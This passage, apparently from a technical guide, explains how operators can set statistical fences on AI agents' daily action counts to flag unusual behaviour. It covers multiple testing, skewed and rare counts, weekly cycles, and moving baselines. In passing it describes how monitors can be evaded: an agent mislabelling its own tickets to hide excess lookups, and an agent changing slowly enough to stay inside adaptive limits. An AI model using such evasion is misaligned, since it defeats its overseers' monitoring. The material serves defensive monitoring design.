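Raising the multiplier, k, can offset the extra false alarms caused by a short history, but the monitor then misses more real changes. With 28 past days and k = 1.5, the false-alarm rate is 2.2%, and the monitor has a 60% chance of flagging the first day after a jump from 40 to 55 lookups. Raising k to about 2.05 lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.7% but also lowers the chance of catching the jump that day to 36%. With a very long history, k = 1.5 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.7% and a 62% chance of catching the jump that day. All these figures are calculated.

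A longer history is better by these figures, but it takes time to collect. An operator who waits for 100 daily values leaves a new agent unmonitored for more than three months, and if its behaviour changes during that time, the change becomes part of the baseline. A longer history also makes the monitor slower to flag small changes. After a jump from 40 to 45 lookups, fences at k = 1.5 flag 7.6% of days with 28 past values but 4.5% with a very long history (calculated), because fences based on fewer values sometimes come out too tight by chance. A reasonable compromise is to start after about four weeks with k near 2 and lower k as more days come in.

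### Many agents and many measures

A false-alarm rate that is tolerable for one agent can overwhelm someone monitoring thousands. Suppose an operator tracks one daily count for each of 12,000 agents, about the number active each day on Salesforce's platform. With very long histories, the false-alarm rate is 0.7%, which means 84 false alarms a day. With only 28 past days per agent, there are about 270 a day, and with 14 there are about 530.

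Tracking more measures per agent increases the number of false alarms. Five independent counts per agent would turn the 84 false alarms into 420. Even an operator with only five agents and four counts for each has 20 series and should expect a false alarm about once a week (all figures are calculated).

The simplest response is to raise k. With very long histories, k = 2.2 would reduce the 84 daily false alarms to about three, but with 28 past days there would still be about 60. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out that stricter thresholds also suppress real anomalies, and suggests that operators ask what fraction of their alerts are false. The expected value of that fraction is the false discovery rate.

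The usual way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995. Gang, Lin and Tong (2025) apply it to the boxplot in *Unifying Boxplots*. They estimate the mean as the midpoint between the quartiles and the standard deviation as the IQR divided by 1.35. They then convert each value into a p-value, the chance that an ordinary value would fall at least that far from the mean. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank i with i × α/n, where α is the chosen false discovery rate and n is the number of values. It finds the last p-value at or below its limit, then flags the value it belongs to and every value ranked before it.

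In their worked example, eleven values have quartiles of 19 and 25, and the three most extreme are 50, 36 and 9. With α at 1%, the comparisons are:

| Value | p-value | Limit | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0000000003 | 0.0009 | Yes |
| 36 | 0.0016 | 0.0018 | Yes |
| 9 | 0.0034 | 0.0027 | No |

Tukey's fences would flag all three. Holm's method, which limits the chance of even one false flag, would flag only the 50. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recommends Holm's method for confirming a claim and Benjamini–Hochberg for screening, where some false positives are acceptable if the list as a whole is reliable. A daily list of agents to investigate is a form of screening, so by that advice Benjamini–Hochberg is the better fit.

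For 12,000 agents, the operator would compute one p-value per agent from its own baseline and run the procedure on all of them each day. At a false discovery rate of 10%, the limit for the most extreme agent is 0.1/12,000, or about 0.000008. An agent with the standard example's baseline would need about 62 lookups for its p-value to fall below that limit. At 60 lookups, its p-value would be about 0.00006, too large to flag if no other agent stood out. If seven other agents had p-values at least as small, its limit would be eight times higher and the procedure would flag it. On a day when no agent has changed, the chance of any alert is at most 10%, compared with 84 false alarms.

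Those figures depend on accurate p-values, which short histories don't provide. With 28 past days per agent, about 20 unchanged agents a day would be flagged even at the strictest limit, because their estimated standard deviations happen to be too small (calculated). The p-values therefore need the same correction for the length of history as the fences. Gang and colleagues acknowledge that their boxplots don't rigorously control error rates, because they use estimated parameters and ignore possible dependence between values.

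Agents on one platform are likely to be dependent, because an update to a shared language model could affect thousands of them at once. *Multiple testing* (2026) notes that p.adjust, R's standard function for adjusting p-values, includes a more conservative variant that is valid under any kind of dependence. With 12,000 agents, this variant makes each limit about ten times stricter (calculated).

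Gang and colleagues have also released an R package, whose manual, *AdaptiveBoxplot* (2025), describes two functions for drawing boxplots. One sets the fences using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, with a default false discovery rate of 1%, and the other uses Holm's method, with a default error rate of 5%. Tong, Lin and colleagues (2026) advise against fixed multipliers for large datasets in *ChauBoxplot and AdaptiveBoxplot*, a guide to this package and a related one. For 100 to 1,000 values, they recommend either Benjamini–Hochberg or the formula that allows half a false flag per sample.

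The package compares the values in a batch with one another, so it isn't a ready-made monitor. Given one agent's history, it looks for odd days within it. To compare agents, the operator would first convert each agent's count for the day into a distance from its own baseline, in standard deviations, and then pass all 12,000 distances to the package as one batch. This method would largely miss a change that affects every agent, because the package estimates the centre from the batch itself. If a model update raised every agent's lookups by two standard deviations, the centre would also rise and hardly any agent would stand out. Running p.adjust on p-values from each agent's own baseline avoids this problem.

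An operator who tracks several measures can run fewer tests by combining them. *The Bag-and-Whisker Plot* (2025) extends the multiple-testing fences to two measures, using a distance that accounts for how they vary together. If a support agent's lookups and messages normally rise and fall together, a day with many lookups and few messages could stand out even though each count is within its own fences. The operator runs one test per agent instead of two, but has to work out which measure caused a flag.

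Controlling the false discovery rate each day doesn't control it over a year. Suppose one agent really changes on each of ten days in a year, and the monitor catches all ten changes. At a daily rate of 10%, about 36 of the other 355 days would still have false alerts, so most of the year's alerts would be false (calculated). *Structure-Adaptive Sequential Testing for Online False Discovery Rate Control* (2020) is part of a line of research on this problem, in which each decision must be made before the next data arrive and the error limit applies to the whole sequence so far. A simpler option is to lower the daily rate to 1%, which would leave about four days a year with false alerts. For a single changed agent, this is equivalent to raising the multiplier from about 2.8 to 3.2.

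## Agent histories that are skewed, mostly zero, cyclical or correlated

The false-alarm rates in the previous section hold for daily counts that are independent and normally distributed. Real counts may be skewed, mostly zero, tied to the working week or correlated from one day to the next, and the fences then flag too many ordinary days or miss unusual ones. The operator can spot many of these problems before computing any fences by plotting the counts once in date order and once by day of the week.

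### Skewed counts

A distribution is skewed when one tail is longer than the other. Counts often have a long upper tail because they can't fall below zero but can rise far above the typical value. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot's coding agent from one week in June 2026. The median session made 13 tool calls, but the mean was 43.6. Durations were even more skewed, with a median of 4.2 minutes and a mean of 62.6. A quarter of sessions lasted at least 39.5 minutes, and a tenth lasted almost three hours or more. The first quartile can't be negative, so the upper fence at k = 1.5 is at most 2.5 × 39.5, or about 99 minutes. Tukey's rule would therefore flag more than 10% of these sessions (calculated).

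The exponential distribution, in which values become steadily rarer as they get larger, is a convenient model of a skewed history. If a support agent's daily lookups follow it with a mean of 40, the quartiles are 11.5 and 55.5 and the fences are −54 and 121. Lookups exceed the upper fence on 4.8% of ordinary days, which is a false alarm every three weeks, compared with every five months for normal data. *Contributions to Outlier Detection Methods* (Dovoedo, 2011) gives the same 4.8% rate. For a lognormal distribution, whose logarithms are normal, the rate is 7.8% if the logarithms have a standard deviation of 1 (calculated). Raising k to 3 lowers the two rates to 0.9% and 3.3%, compared with 0.0002% for normal data.

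The negative lower fence is arguably the worse problem. No count can be below −54, so an agent that normally makes 40 lookups a day could stop making them without triggering a flag.

Copilot's sessions came from 3.2 million users, so they don't show how skewed one agent's daily totals are. Adding up many tasks reduces skew. If an agent handles 40 independent tickets a day and the work per ticket is exponentially distributed, Tukey's rule flags only 0.9% of the daily totals (calculated). Summing no longer reduces skew this way when one task can make up most of a day's total. In *TraceLab* (2026), a University of Washington study of coding agents' workloads, the median response took about 38 seconds and the mean about four minutes, and the slowest 1% took nearly 44 minutes or more.

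### Changing the scale

An operator can check for skew by comparing the distances from the median to the two quartiles. In the exponential example, Q1 is 16 below the median and Q3 is 28 above it. The simplest remedy is to take the logarithm or square root of every count, compute the fences on the new scale and convert them back.

For lognormal counts with a median of 40, computing the fences on a log scale puts them at 2.7 and 594 and returns the false-alarm rate to 0.7%. The lower fence can now flag low counts, but zero has no logarithm, so the operator must either add one to every count first or treat a zero as below the fence. The upper fence is very high because this agent's counts vary widely on ordinary days. If the agent made 400 lookups on a day when it would usually make 40, the rule would miss it. If the variation comes from the number of tickets, dividing each day's count by that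 number will help more than any change of scale.

Iglewicz and Hoaglin describe a way to choose the scale that doesn't depend on the most extreme values. With a median of M, it uses

w = (Q1 + Q3)/2 − M

z = [(M − Q1)² + (Q3 − M)²] / 4M

p = 1 − w/z

The operator then raises every count to a round power near p. A power of 1 leaves the counts unchanged, 0.5 is a square root, and 0 stands for a logarithm. The formula gives 0.38 for the exponential distribution, which suggests a square root, and 0.19 for the lognormal distribution, which suggests a logarithm (both values calculated). Iglewicz and Hoaglin repeat the calculation with pairs of values further out than the quartiles, and trust the answer only if the results are similar.

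Iglewicz and Hoaglin's own example shows the risk of changing the scale too quickly. It uses the blood lead levels of 33 children whose fathers worked at a battery factory. One child's level, 73, was above the upper fence of 66. Because environmental data are often lognormal, they took logarithms, and the level was no longer flagged. But the formula indicated squaring the values, a change in the opposite direction, and a plot showed two clumps of children. The two highest levels, 73 and 62, belonged to children whose fathers had jobs with high exposure to lead and poor hygiene, so the logarithm had removed a flag that had a real cause. An operator should therefore look for groups and cycles in an agent's history before concluding that it is skewed.

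### Fences that allow for skew

Another option is to keep the original scale and move the fences. Hubert and Vandervieren (2008), in *An adjusted boxplot for skewed distributions*, do this with the medcouple, a measure of skew that a few extreme values can't distort much. To compute it, take every pair made of one value a below the median M and one value b above it, and calculate

h = [(b − M) − (M − a)] / (b − a)

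The medcouple, MC, is the median of all these results. With a median of 40, for example, the pair 30 and 60 gives (20 − 10)/30 = 0.33. (Values equal to the median need a special rule.) MC lies between −1 and 1, and is zero for a symmetrical distribution and positive for one with a long upper tail. When MC is zero or positive, the fences are

lower fence = Q1 − 1.5 × e^(−4MC) × IQR

upper fence = Q3 + 1.5 × e^(3MC) × IQR

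When MC is negative, the exponents are −3MC and 4MC. A symmetrical history gives Tukey's ordinary fences. R Documentation's *Statistics for Skewness-adjusted Boxplots* describes a function that does the calculation.

For the exponential distribution, MC is exactly one third, so the upper arm of the boxplot becomes 2.7 times as long and the lower arm shrinks to about a quarter of its length. With a mean of 40 lookups, the fences are −6 and 235. The false-alarm rate falls to 0.3%, but the monitor still can't flag an agent that makes no lookups, because the lower fence is below zero.

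The table compares this rule with several others. Walker's rule, published in 2018, multiplies the upper arm by (Q3 − M)/(M − Q1) and divides the lower arm by the same ratio. All the rates are calculated for a very long history.

| Rule | Exponential values flagged | Lognormal values flagged | Lower fence above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tukey, k = 1.5 | 4.8% | 7.8% | No |
| Tukey, k = 3 | 0.9% | 3.3% | No |
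| Tukey on square roots | 1.0% | 3.8% | No |
| Tukey on logarithms | 2.7% | 0.7% | Yes |
| Walker | 1.5% | 3.4% | No |
| Hubert and Vandervieren | 0.3% | 1.7% | Lognormal only |

After a log transform, the boxplot rule flags 2.7% of days, almost all of them unusually quiet, because the logarithm overcorrects exponential data and turns a long upper tail into a long lower one.

Verardi and Vermandele (2016), in *Outlier identification for skewed and/or heavy-tailed unimodal multivariate distributions*, explain that Hubert and Vandervieren chose their exponents by simulation, aiming to leave about 0.7% of ordinary values outside the fences. The simulations covered only distributions with a medcouple below 0.6, so the rate may be quite different for more skewed data. An operator who wants a different false-alarm rate would have to rerun the simulations. Short histories make the medcouple estimate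 less accurate, and the exponent magnifies the error. If the estimate is 0.2 too high, the upper arm is 1.8 times as long as it should be (calculated).

*ggskewboxplots* (Cavus, 2025) compared seven rules on samples of 20, 50 and 100 values from 2,401 distributions with different amounts of skew and tail weight. Tukey's rule flagged many ordinary values and missed many planted outliers. Walker's rule and another that measures skew from the quartiles gave the best and most consistent results. Cavus's medcouple rule did better than Tukey's but worse than those two. However, it used a simplified medcouple and different exponents from Hubert and Vandervieren's, so the comparison doesn't show whether their original rule is worse than Walker's.

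An operator who knows what kind of distribution the counts follow can fit that distribution and set the fences in its tails. Lin and colleagues demonstrate this with the gamma distribution, which includes the exponential as a special case. They estimate its shape as the squared mean divided by the variance, and its scale as the variance divided by the mean. In a test of the same approach on 50,000 ordinary values from a skewed distribution, Tukey's rule flagged 1,102 and the fitted fences flagged two. Those fences are designed to allow an average of half a false flag per sample, which suits a finished batch. For a monitor, the operator could instead place 0.35% of the fitted distribution beyond each fence. In the exponential example, this gives fences of 0.14 and 226, so only a day with no lookups would fall below the lower fence.

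Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the right distribution family is often unknown. If the operator wrongly fitted a lognormal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation to the exponential counts, the fences would be 3 and 267, and the lower fence would flag 7% of ordinary days (calculated). Fitting the distribution from the mean and variance also loses the boxplot's resistance to logging faults, so the operator has to clean the history first.

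### Heavy tails without skew

Some histories are symmetrical but have more extreme values than a normal distribution. Lin and colleagues also drew 50,000 ordinary values from Student's t distribution with eight degrees of freedom, which resembles a normal distribution with somewhat heavier tails. Tukey's rule flagged 1,104 of them, or 2.2%. Adjusting for skew can't help because the distribution is symmetrical, but raising k to about 2 would bring the rate back to 0.7% (calculated).

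Retries are one likely source of extreme values in agent logs. Liu and colleagues found that tools failed in 9% of turns, where a turn is everything an agent does in response to one user prompt, and that retries could multiply the computing work by up to four. An operator who counts all attempts will therefore see more extreme days than one who counts only successful lookups. It still makes sense to keep attempts as a separate series, because they may be the first sign that a tool is broken.

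For data that are both skewed and heavy-tailed, Verardi and Vermandele use a distribution of Tukey's with one parameter for each property. A standard normal value z becomes

(1/g) × (e^(gz) − 1) × e^(hz²/2)

where g controls the skew and h the weight of the tails. They estimate the parameters from the quartiles, the median and the 10th and 90th percentiles. In a 28-day history, only about three days lie beyond each of those outer percentiles, so this method needs much more data than most new agents have.

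### Rare actions

The agent actions that worry an operator most may be rare. Suppose the support agent sends a message to an outside address once every four days on average, and the messages are independent. The daily count then follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.25. The count is zero on 78% of days, so both quartiles and both fences are zero. Tukey's rule therefore flags every day with a message, which is 22% of days. Changing k makes no difference because it multiplies an IQR of zero.

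A slightly more active agent has a much lower false-alarm rate. At a mean of 0.30 messages a day, 74% of days have no messages, so Q3 is 1 and the upper fence is 2.5. The rule then flags only days with three or more messages, which make up 0.4% of all days. The rate drops because Q3 rises from 0 to 1 once fewer than three quarters of days are zeros. With four weeks of history, an agent that averages 0.25 messages a day could fall above or below that threshold by chance (all figures calculated).

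To avoid this, the operator can take the limit directly from the Poisson distribution. With a mean of 0.25, two or more messages occur on 2.6% of days and three or more on 0.2%, so three is a sensible limit. The usual three-standard-deviation limit would be 0.25 + 3 × 0.5 = 1.75, which would flag days with two messages and raise about 12 times as many false alarms. The estimated mean is uncertain when actions are rare, and an agent that really averaged 0.5 messages a day would reach three on 1.4% of days.

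Poisson limits also assume that one message doesn't make another more likely, which is false if the agent sends three messages about every difficult ticket. In a Poisson series the variance equals the mean, so a much larger variance is a sign that messages come in bursts. Counting tickets with at least one outside message, instead of counting every message, may fix this, as long as someone also watches for tickets with an unusual number of messages.

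The other approach is to measure the time between actions. In the example, the gaps between messages follow an exponential distribution with a mean of four days. A gap of more than 22.6 days has a probability of 0.35%, so timing the gaps can reveal that the agent has stopped sending messages, which daily counts that are mostly zero can't do. A single short gap is weak evidence of a burst, because the matching lower limit is only 20 minutes, so it is better to time several messages together. If the third message after a given one arrives within 1.2 days of it, that is about as unlikely as a gap of 22.6 days (calculated). This method also catches bursts that run past midnight, which daily counts would split in two.

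Boxplot fences can also be adapted to these times. Dovoedo designed charts for them that measure the fences from the median and use a separate multiplier for each side. Right skew is a reason to measure from the median rather than Q3, because Q3 varies more from sample to sample. For exponential data, its sampling variance is three times the median's (calculated). Dovoedo's charts check for unusual values within an existing history, so a monitor checking new values would need wider limits.

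### Daily and weekly cycles

Many agents are most active during people's working hours. Copilot's activity peaked in the daytime at roughly four to five times its baseline and fell overnight and at the weekend.

Suppose a support agent makes 40 lookups on every weekday and five on each weekend day. Weekend days are 29% of the total, slightly more than a quarter, so Q1 is 5. Q3 is 40, so the IQR is 35 and the fences are −47.5 and 92.5. If the agent doubles its weekday lookups to 80, the rule doesn't flag it. It also doesn't flag 40 lookups on a Sunday, eight times the usual number, or a Tuesday with none.

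If only Sundays are quiet, however, the rule flags every Sunday, 52 times a year. Sundays are 14% of days, too few to reach Q1, so both quartiles come from the other six days. If those days follow the standard example, with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 5, the fences are about 21 and 56 (calculated), and Sundays fall below the lower one.

Dividing by workload may not remove a cycle. Copilot had fewer sessions at the weekend, but they averaged roughly 28 to 34 tool calls each, compared with 23 to 29 on weekdays. Calls per session would therefore have their own weekly cycle, rising at the weekend when total calls fall. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers might take on more ambitious tasks when nobody interrupts them.

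The obvious remedy is to use separate fences for weekdays and weekends, but this divides an already short history. Four weeks contain 20 weekdays and eight weekend days. At k = 1.5, the approximation from the previous section gives false-alarm rates of about 3% for weekdays and 8% for weekends. Separate fences for each day of the week would be based on four values each, which is far too few.

Removing the cycle makes better use of the data. The operator subtracts the usual count for that kind of day from each day's count, divides by that kind of day's usual spread, and computes one set of fences from all 28 results. The division matters because weekend counts are usually smaller and vary less. If weekday counts have a standard deviation of 5 and weekend counts have one of 2, ten extra lookups are two standard deviations on a Tuesday but five on a Sunday. The operator needs to group public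 holidays with weekends, or the monitor will flag them as unusually quiet weekdays.

Hourly counts need the same treatment for the time of day. Daily counts can have a similar problem if the log's midnight falls in the middle of the customers' working day, for example because the servers use a different time zone. Starting each day at a quiet hour fixes that.

### Mixed kinds of task

A mixture of tasks affects fences much as a weekly cycle does, except that the groups don't follow the calendar. Suppose a password reset takes the support agent two lookups and a payment dispute takes 20, and the operator applies Tukey's rule to lookups per ticket. If disputes are 10% of tickets, both quartiles are 2 and the rule flags every dispute. If disputes are 40%, the quartiles are 2 and 20 and the upper fence is 47. The agent could then read 20 customers' records during a password reset without being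 flagged.

The mix can also change daily totals without any change in how the agent works. With 36 resets and four disputes, the agent makes 152 lookups. With 32 resets and eight disputes, it makes 224, an increase of 47% on the same number of tickets. Dividing by the number of tickets doesn't remove the increase, because disputes need more lookups than resets and now make up a larger share of the tickets.

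A plot of lookups per ticket would show two clumps, like the plot of the children's lead levels. Real mixtures can be much wider. Liu and colleagues sorted Copilot's users into five types, and the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) per turn ranged from 23,000 for one type to 1.1 million for another. An agent that serves several of these types will have an uneven history even if its treatment of each user never changes.

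The best remedy is to calculate separate fences for each kind of task, so that the monitor compares resets only with resets. If some kinds are too rare for that, the operator can calculate the expected total from the day's mix, here 2 × resets + 20 × disputes, and apply the fences to the difference between the actual and expected totals. Either way, each ticket's label should come from the customer or the ticketing system, because an agent that labels its own tickets can make an excessive number of lookups look normal by calling a password reset a dispute.

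### Correlated days

An agent's busy days may also follow one another, a pattern called autocorrelation, for example because a backlog takes several days to clear or a project lasts a week. To measure it, the operator removes any weekly cycle, then calculates the correlation between each day's count and the previous day's. In 28 days of independent counts, that correlation can reach 0.4 or -0.4 by chance, so an operator with a short history can detect only strong autocorrelation.

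In a simple model, each day's distance from the average is a fixed share of the previous day's distance plus fresh random variation. If the share is 0.8, a day that follows one with ten extra lookups will have eight extra on average. The share is also the correlation between neighbouring days.

With a very long history, autocorrelation leaves the overall false-alarm rate at 0.7% for normally distributed counts, but it makes the false alarms come in runs. After one false alarm, the chance of another the next day is about 8% if the correlation between consecutive days is 0.5, and 31% if it is 0.8 (calculated). Three flags in a row may therefore be one busy spell rather than three separate pieces of evidence, so the operator should investigate them as a single incident.

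When the history is short, correlation between neighbouring days also raises the false-alarm rate, because a few weeks may cover only part of the agent's normal range. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation is typically about 0.77 of its long-run value in a 14-day window and about 0.87 in a 28-day window. Those 28 days give about as much information about the agent's average as four independent days would. A large-sample calculation puts the false-alarm rate of 28-day fences at about 7% on days well after the window, compared with 2.2% for independent days. The true rate would be higher, because that calculation leaves out the narrower spread within the window.

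Collecting a longer history is the safest remedy. Another is to predict each day's count from the day before and apply the fences to the prediction errors. In the standard example, with a correlation of 0.8, a day with 50 lookups gives a prediction of 48 for the next day. The prediction errors have a standard deviation of 3, so the fences are about 40 and 56. The model's values have to be estimated from past data, and estimation errors will widen or narrow the fences.

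This makes the monitor much more likely to flag a sudden change on its first day. If the agent's mean jumps from 40 to 55, the chance of a flag that day is 99%, compared with 62% with ordinary fences. From the second day, the prediction includes most of the increase, so the chance drops to about 5% a day (calculated). An operator who waits for a second flag before opening the log would probably miss the change.

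## Sudden jumps measured against fixed and moving baselines

How long a monitor keeps flagging a jump depends largely on which past days the operator uses to compute the fences. If the operator computes them once, from a period of normal work, the flags continue for as long as the jump lasts. If they are recomputed every day from recent counts, the flags usually stop within about a week, because by then the new counts make up enough of the history to move the fences.

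### Fixed and moving baselines

For a fixed baseline, the operator chooses a reference period, checks it for odd days, computes the fences once and compares every later day with them. For a moving baseline, the operator computes new fences each day from the previous W days, called the window. The new day's count is then added to the window and the oldest count is removed.

A fixed baseline records how the agent behaved when somebody last checked it, but any mistake in that baseline persists. A moving window replaces days that happened to be unusual within a few weeks, and its fences adjust to harmless growth without manual changes.

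*Segmented Confidence Sequences and Multi-Scale Adaptive Confidence Segments for Anomaly Detection* (Li and Gautam, 2025) compares a fixed limit with several moving (adaptive) ones on sensor records from chip manufacturing. The fixed limit caught 6 of 143 defects with 12 false alarms, and one adaptive method caught 30 with 81 false alarms. Much of that gain may come from flagging more records, since the adaptive method flagged 6% of them and the fixed limit flagged only 1%. A fairer test would compare the methods at the same number of false alarms.

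### A single extreme day and the first days of a jump

The boxplot rule handles a single extreme day well with either a fixed or a moving baseline. If the support agent makes 400 lookups one Tuesday, both baselines flag it. That day then enters the moving 28-day window, but it raises the upper fence only from 53.5 to about 54.4 (calculated). A limit of three standard deviations above the mean would rise from 55 to about 257 for four weeks and could hide other bad days, an effect called masking.

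The rule also catches the start of a large jump. The next table shows the standard example when the average jumps from 40 lookups to a new level and stays there. As in the rest of this section, the figures use the quartiles that a very long sample with the same mix of old and new days would have. Fences from a real 28-day window would typically be about three lookups higher or lower.

| New average | Chance of a flag on the first day | Expected flags in four weeks, fixed baseline | Expected flags in four weeks, 28-day window |
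|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24% | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| 55 | 62% | 17.3 | 2.5 |
| 60 | 90% | 25.3 | 4.6 |

The chance of a flag on the first day is the same for both baselines, because no new counts have entered the window yet. With a jump to 50, the fixed baseline is almost certain to flag at least one day within two weeks, but the moving baseline misses the jump completely more than a third of the time.

### How a moving window absorbs a jump

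The jump from 40 to 60, which is four standard deviations, shows how the flags stop.

| Day after the jump | New days in the window | Q1 | Q3 | Upper fence | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 36.6 | 43.4 | 53.5 | 90% |
| 3 | 2 | 36.9 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 82% |
| 5 | 4 | 37.3 | 45.7 | 58.5 | 62% |
| 6 | 5 | 37.4 | 46.8 | 60.8 | 44% |
| 7 | 6 | 37.6 | 48.3 | 64.3 | 19% |
| 8 | 7 | 37.8 | 51.2 | 71.1 | 1% |
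| 15 | 14 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 90.0 | Almost 0% |
| 29 | 28 | 56.6 | 63.4 | 73.5 | 0.7% |

By the sixth day the fence is above the agent's new average, and from the eighth the monitor raises almost no alarms, even though the agent hasn't returned to its old level. An operator who checks the dashboard two weeks after the jump would see no current alarms and might conclude that the problem had gone away.

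The fences are also widest when half the window is old and half is new. On day 15 they are at 10 and 90. From day 10 to day 22, the monitor would not flag a day with 80 lookups, which is twice the original average and four standard deviations above the new average. A second problem during this period could go unnoticed.

By day 29 the window holds only days from after the jump, and the fences are 46.5 and 73.5 lookups. If somebody then fixes the agent and it goes back to 40 lookups a day, the monitor has a 90% chance of flagging the first normal day.

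The flags stop after about a week because of the interquartile range's breakdown value. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) defines an estimate's breakdown value as the smallest share of the data that would have to be replaced to push the estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean and standard deviation of a large sample, it is close to 0%, because one bad value is enough. For the interquartile range it is 25%, which is seven days of a 28-day window. Until the window contains seven days at the new level, Q3 is still one of the old counts, although a higher one each day. After that, the new level begins to set Q3 directly.

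This is why a bigger jump hardly prolongs the alarm. If the agent jumps to 400 lookups a day instead of 60, the upper fence is still only about 65 on the seventh day, and the monitor flags the count. On the eighth or ninth day, depending on how the software computes quartiles, the fence passes 400 and the flags stop.

The median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their own median, are harder to break, each with a breakdown value of 50%. Fences built from them and set equally far from the mean would still raise only about 5.4 flags after the jump to 60, compared with 4.6. The fences widen well before the estimates break, and the new days eventually become the majority. Rousseeuw (2019) notes in the lecture slides *Robust Statistics* that an estimator can't tell outliers from regular values once more than half the data are outliers. Robust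 methods fit the majority of the data, which after two weeks at 60 lookups comes from the changed agent.

Raising the multiplier makes the problem worse. At k = 3, fixed fences would flag the jump to 60 after about four days on average, but moving fences would miss it entirely 55% of the time, because the fence rises before any of the new counts exceeds it. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) describes a similar problem when a drift detector is used with a classifier that retrains itself. The alarm threshold has to be high enough to ignore noise, but low enough for the evidence of drift to reach it before the classifier adapts and the evidence disappears.

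### Shorter windows and gaps

A moving baseline adjusts to a jump faster when its window is shorter. A well-known example from disease surveillance is the Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), whose formulas appear in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*. Its simplest version, C1, raises an alarm when a count is more than three standard deviations above the mean of the previous seven counts.

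If ordinary variation is small, C1 can flag a lasting jump of size δ only once. On the second day, the window holds six old values and one new one, so its mean has risen by δ/7 and that day's count is 0.86δ above it. The standard deviation of the seven values is δ/√7, which puts the three-standard-deviation limit 1.13δ above the mean, so the second count is inside the limit whatever the size of the jump. Another version, C2, leaves a gap of two values between the window and the count under test, which allows three flags instead of one.

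A gap like this delays the baseline's absorption of a jump by the length of the gap. *Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data* describes a system with a 50-day baseline and a ten-day gap. With a ten-day gap before its 28-day window, the support agent's monitor would keep flagging the jump to 60 for about two and a half weeks. It would also take ten days longer to adjust to harmless changes.

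Very short windows also make the limits unstable. In *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, an algorithm with a seven-day baseline detected eight extra fever cases at one emergency department 47% of the time. A revised algorithm with a 28-day baseline detected them 71% of the time, and its threshold was much steadier. The revision also adjusted for the number of visits and set a higher minimum for the standard deviation, so the longer baseline explains only part of the improvement.

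### Control charts for groups of agents

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) reports the most direct test of fixed and moving limits on AI agents. The test monitored a group of agents that learn from one another, and measured what the agents said instead of counting their actions.

At each step, the method puts the same questions to every agent and uses an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers get similar lists. It measures the distance between every pair of agents, including the same agent at different steps, and places them on a map that preserves those distances as well as possible. It then compares the group's position at each step with its position at every other step. This produces one number per step for the group, which rises or falls as the group's answers change.

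The limits are the mean of that number plus or minus k standard deviations. Fixed limits come from an initial period, and adaptive limits come from the most recent w steps.

The main experiments used five agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, each with its own memory of questions and answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and ten had answers that changed from time to time, like a weather report. Each agent started with a different share of the answers and had to ask the others for the rest. Agents that never replaced an old answer soon scored about 20% on the changing questions, about the same as guessing, so the agents needed to keep learning to stay useful.

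Helm and colleagues set fixed limits from steps 100 to 300. As the agents went on learning, the group's number drifted below the lower limit and set off repeated false alarms. Adaptive limits based on the last 200 steps followed the drift, and the number mostly stayed inside them. The adaptive limits still caught a sudden change when one agent switched within ten steps to giving a set phrase in place of most of its answers. The number moved sharply and crossed the limits several times in a row. The paper also shows, by simulation and proof, that an agent can deliberately avoid crossing adaptive limits by changing slowly enough.

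For independent, normally distributed values, the paper gives the false-alarm rate of the adaptive limits as

P(|T| > k × √(w / (w + 1)))

where T follows Student's t distribution with w − 1 degrees of freedom. At k = 3 the rate is about 0.3% for a window of 200 and 0.65% for a window of 28 (calculated), against 1.4% for boxplot fences based on 28 days. The boxplot earns some of that back after a jump. With 28-day windows and limits at three standard deviations, the jump to 60 lookups would raise about 3.8 flags under the boxplot rule and 1.8 under the mean and standard deviation.

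The paper proves that after a lasting jump, adaptive limits can detect the change at a rate above their false-alarm rate only for the next w steps. After that, the whole window comes from after the jump, so its values and the new value have shifted equally and the distance between them is the same as before. The same argument applies to the boxplot, because adding 20 to every count adds 20 to both fences.

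In practice the flags stop much sooner than w steps. Helm and colleagues approximate the remaining signal as shrinking in proportion to the share of new values in the window. By that approximation, when seven of the 28 days are new, a limit of three standard deviations would still flag half the days at the new level of 60 lookups. But mixing the two levels also doubles the standard deviation, from 5 to 10. This raises the limit to 75 and lowers the chance of a flag to near 0.1% (calculated). The approximation works better for small jumps.

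These results don't carry over directly to counts from an action log. The agents were simple and answered questions instead of using tools. The method also computes the positions for all steps together, so the number for one step depends on later steps, and a live monitor would need a different version. The chart monitors the group as a whole, so an alarm doesn't identify which agent changed.

### Leaving flagged days out of the baseline

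A common fix is to exclude flagged days from the moving window so that abnormal counts can't shift the fences. The veterinary surveillance system similarly filters possible outbreaks out of its baseline automatically.

For this to work, the window has to hold the last 28 unflagged days, however old they are. If it covered the last 28 calendar days and skipped the flagged ones, four weeks after the jump to 60 lookups it would contain about three counts, too few for quartiles. Capping flagged counts at the fence doesn't help either. A capped count is still among the highest in the window, and quartiles depend on how many values lie above and below them. After seven capped days, Q3 would be almost the same as without the cap.

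Leaving flagged days out of the baseline keeps the alarm going, though not always permanently. After a jump to 60, about one day in ten at the new level falls below the fence by chance and enters the baseline, which raises the fence and makes later days more likely to enter. Seven such days accumulate in roughly a month, and the flags then mostly stop. After a jump to 70, only about one day in 2,000 enters at first, so the alarm is effectively permanent.

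A permanent alarm is useful if the agent is misbehaving, but a nuisance if the shop has just gained customers. The rule raises the same alarm in both cases, so someone has to investigate and decide whether to reset the baseline.

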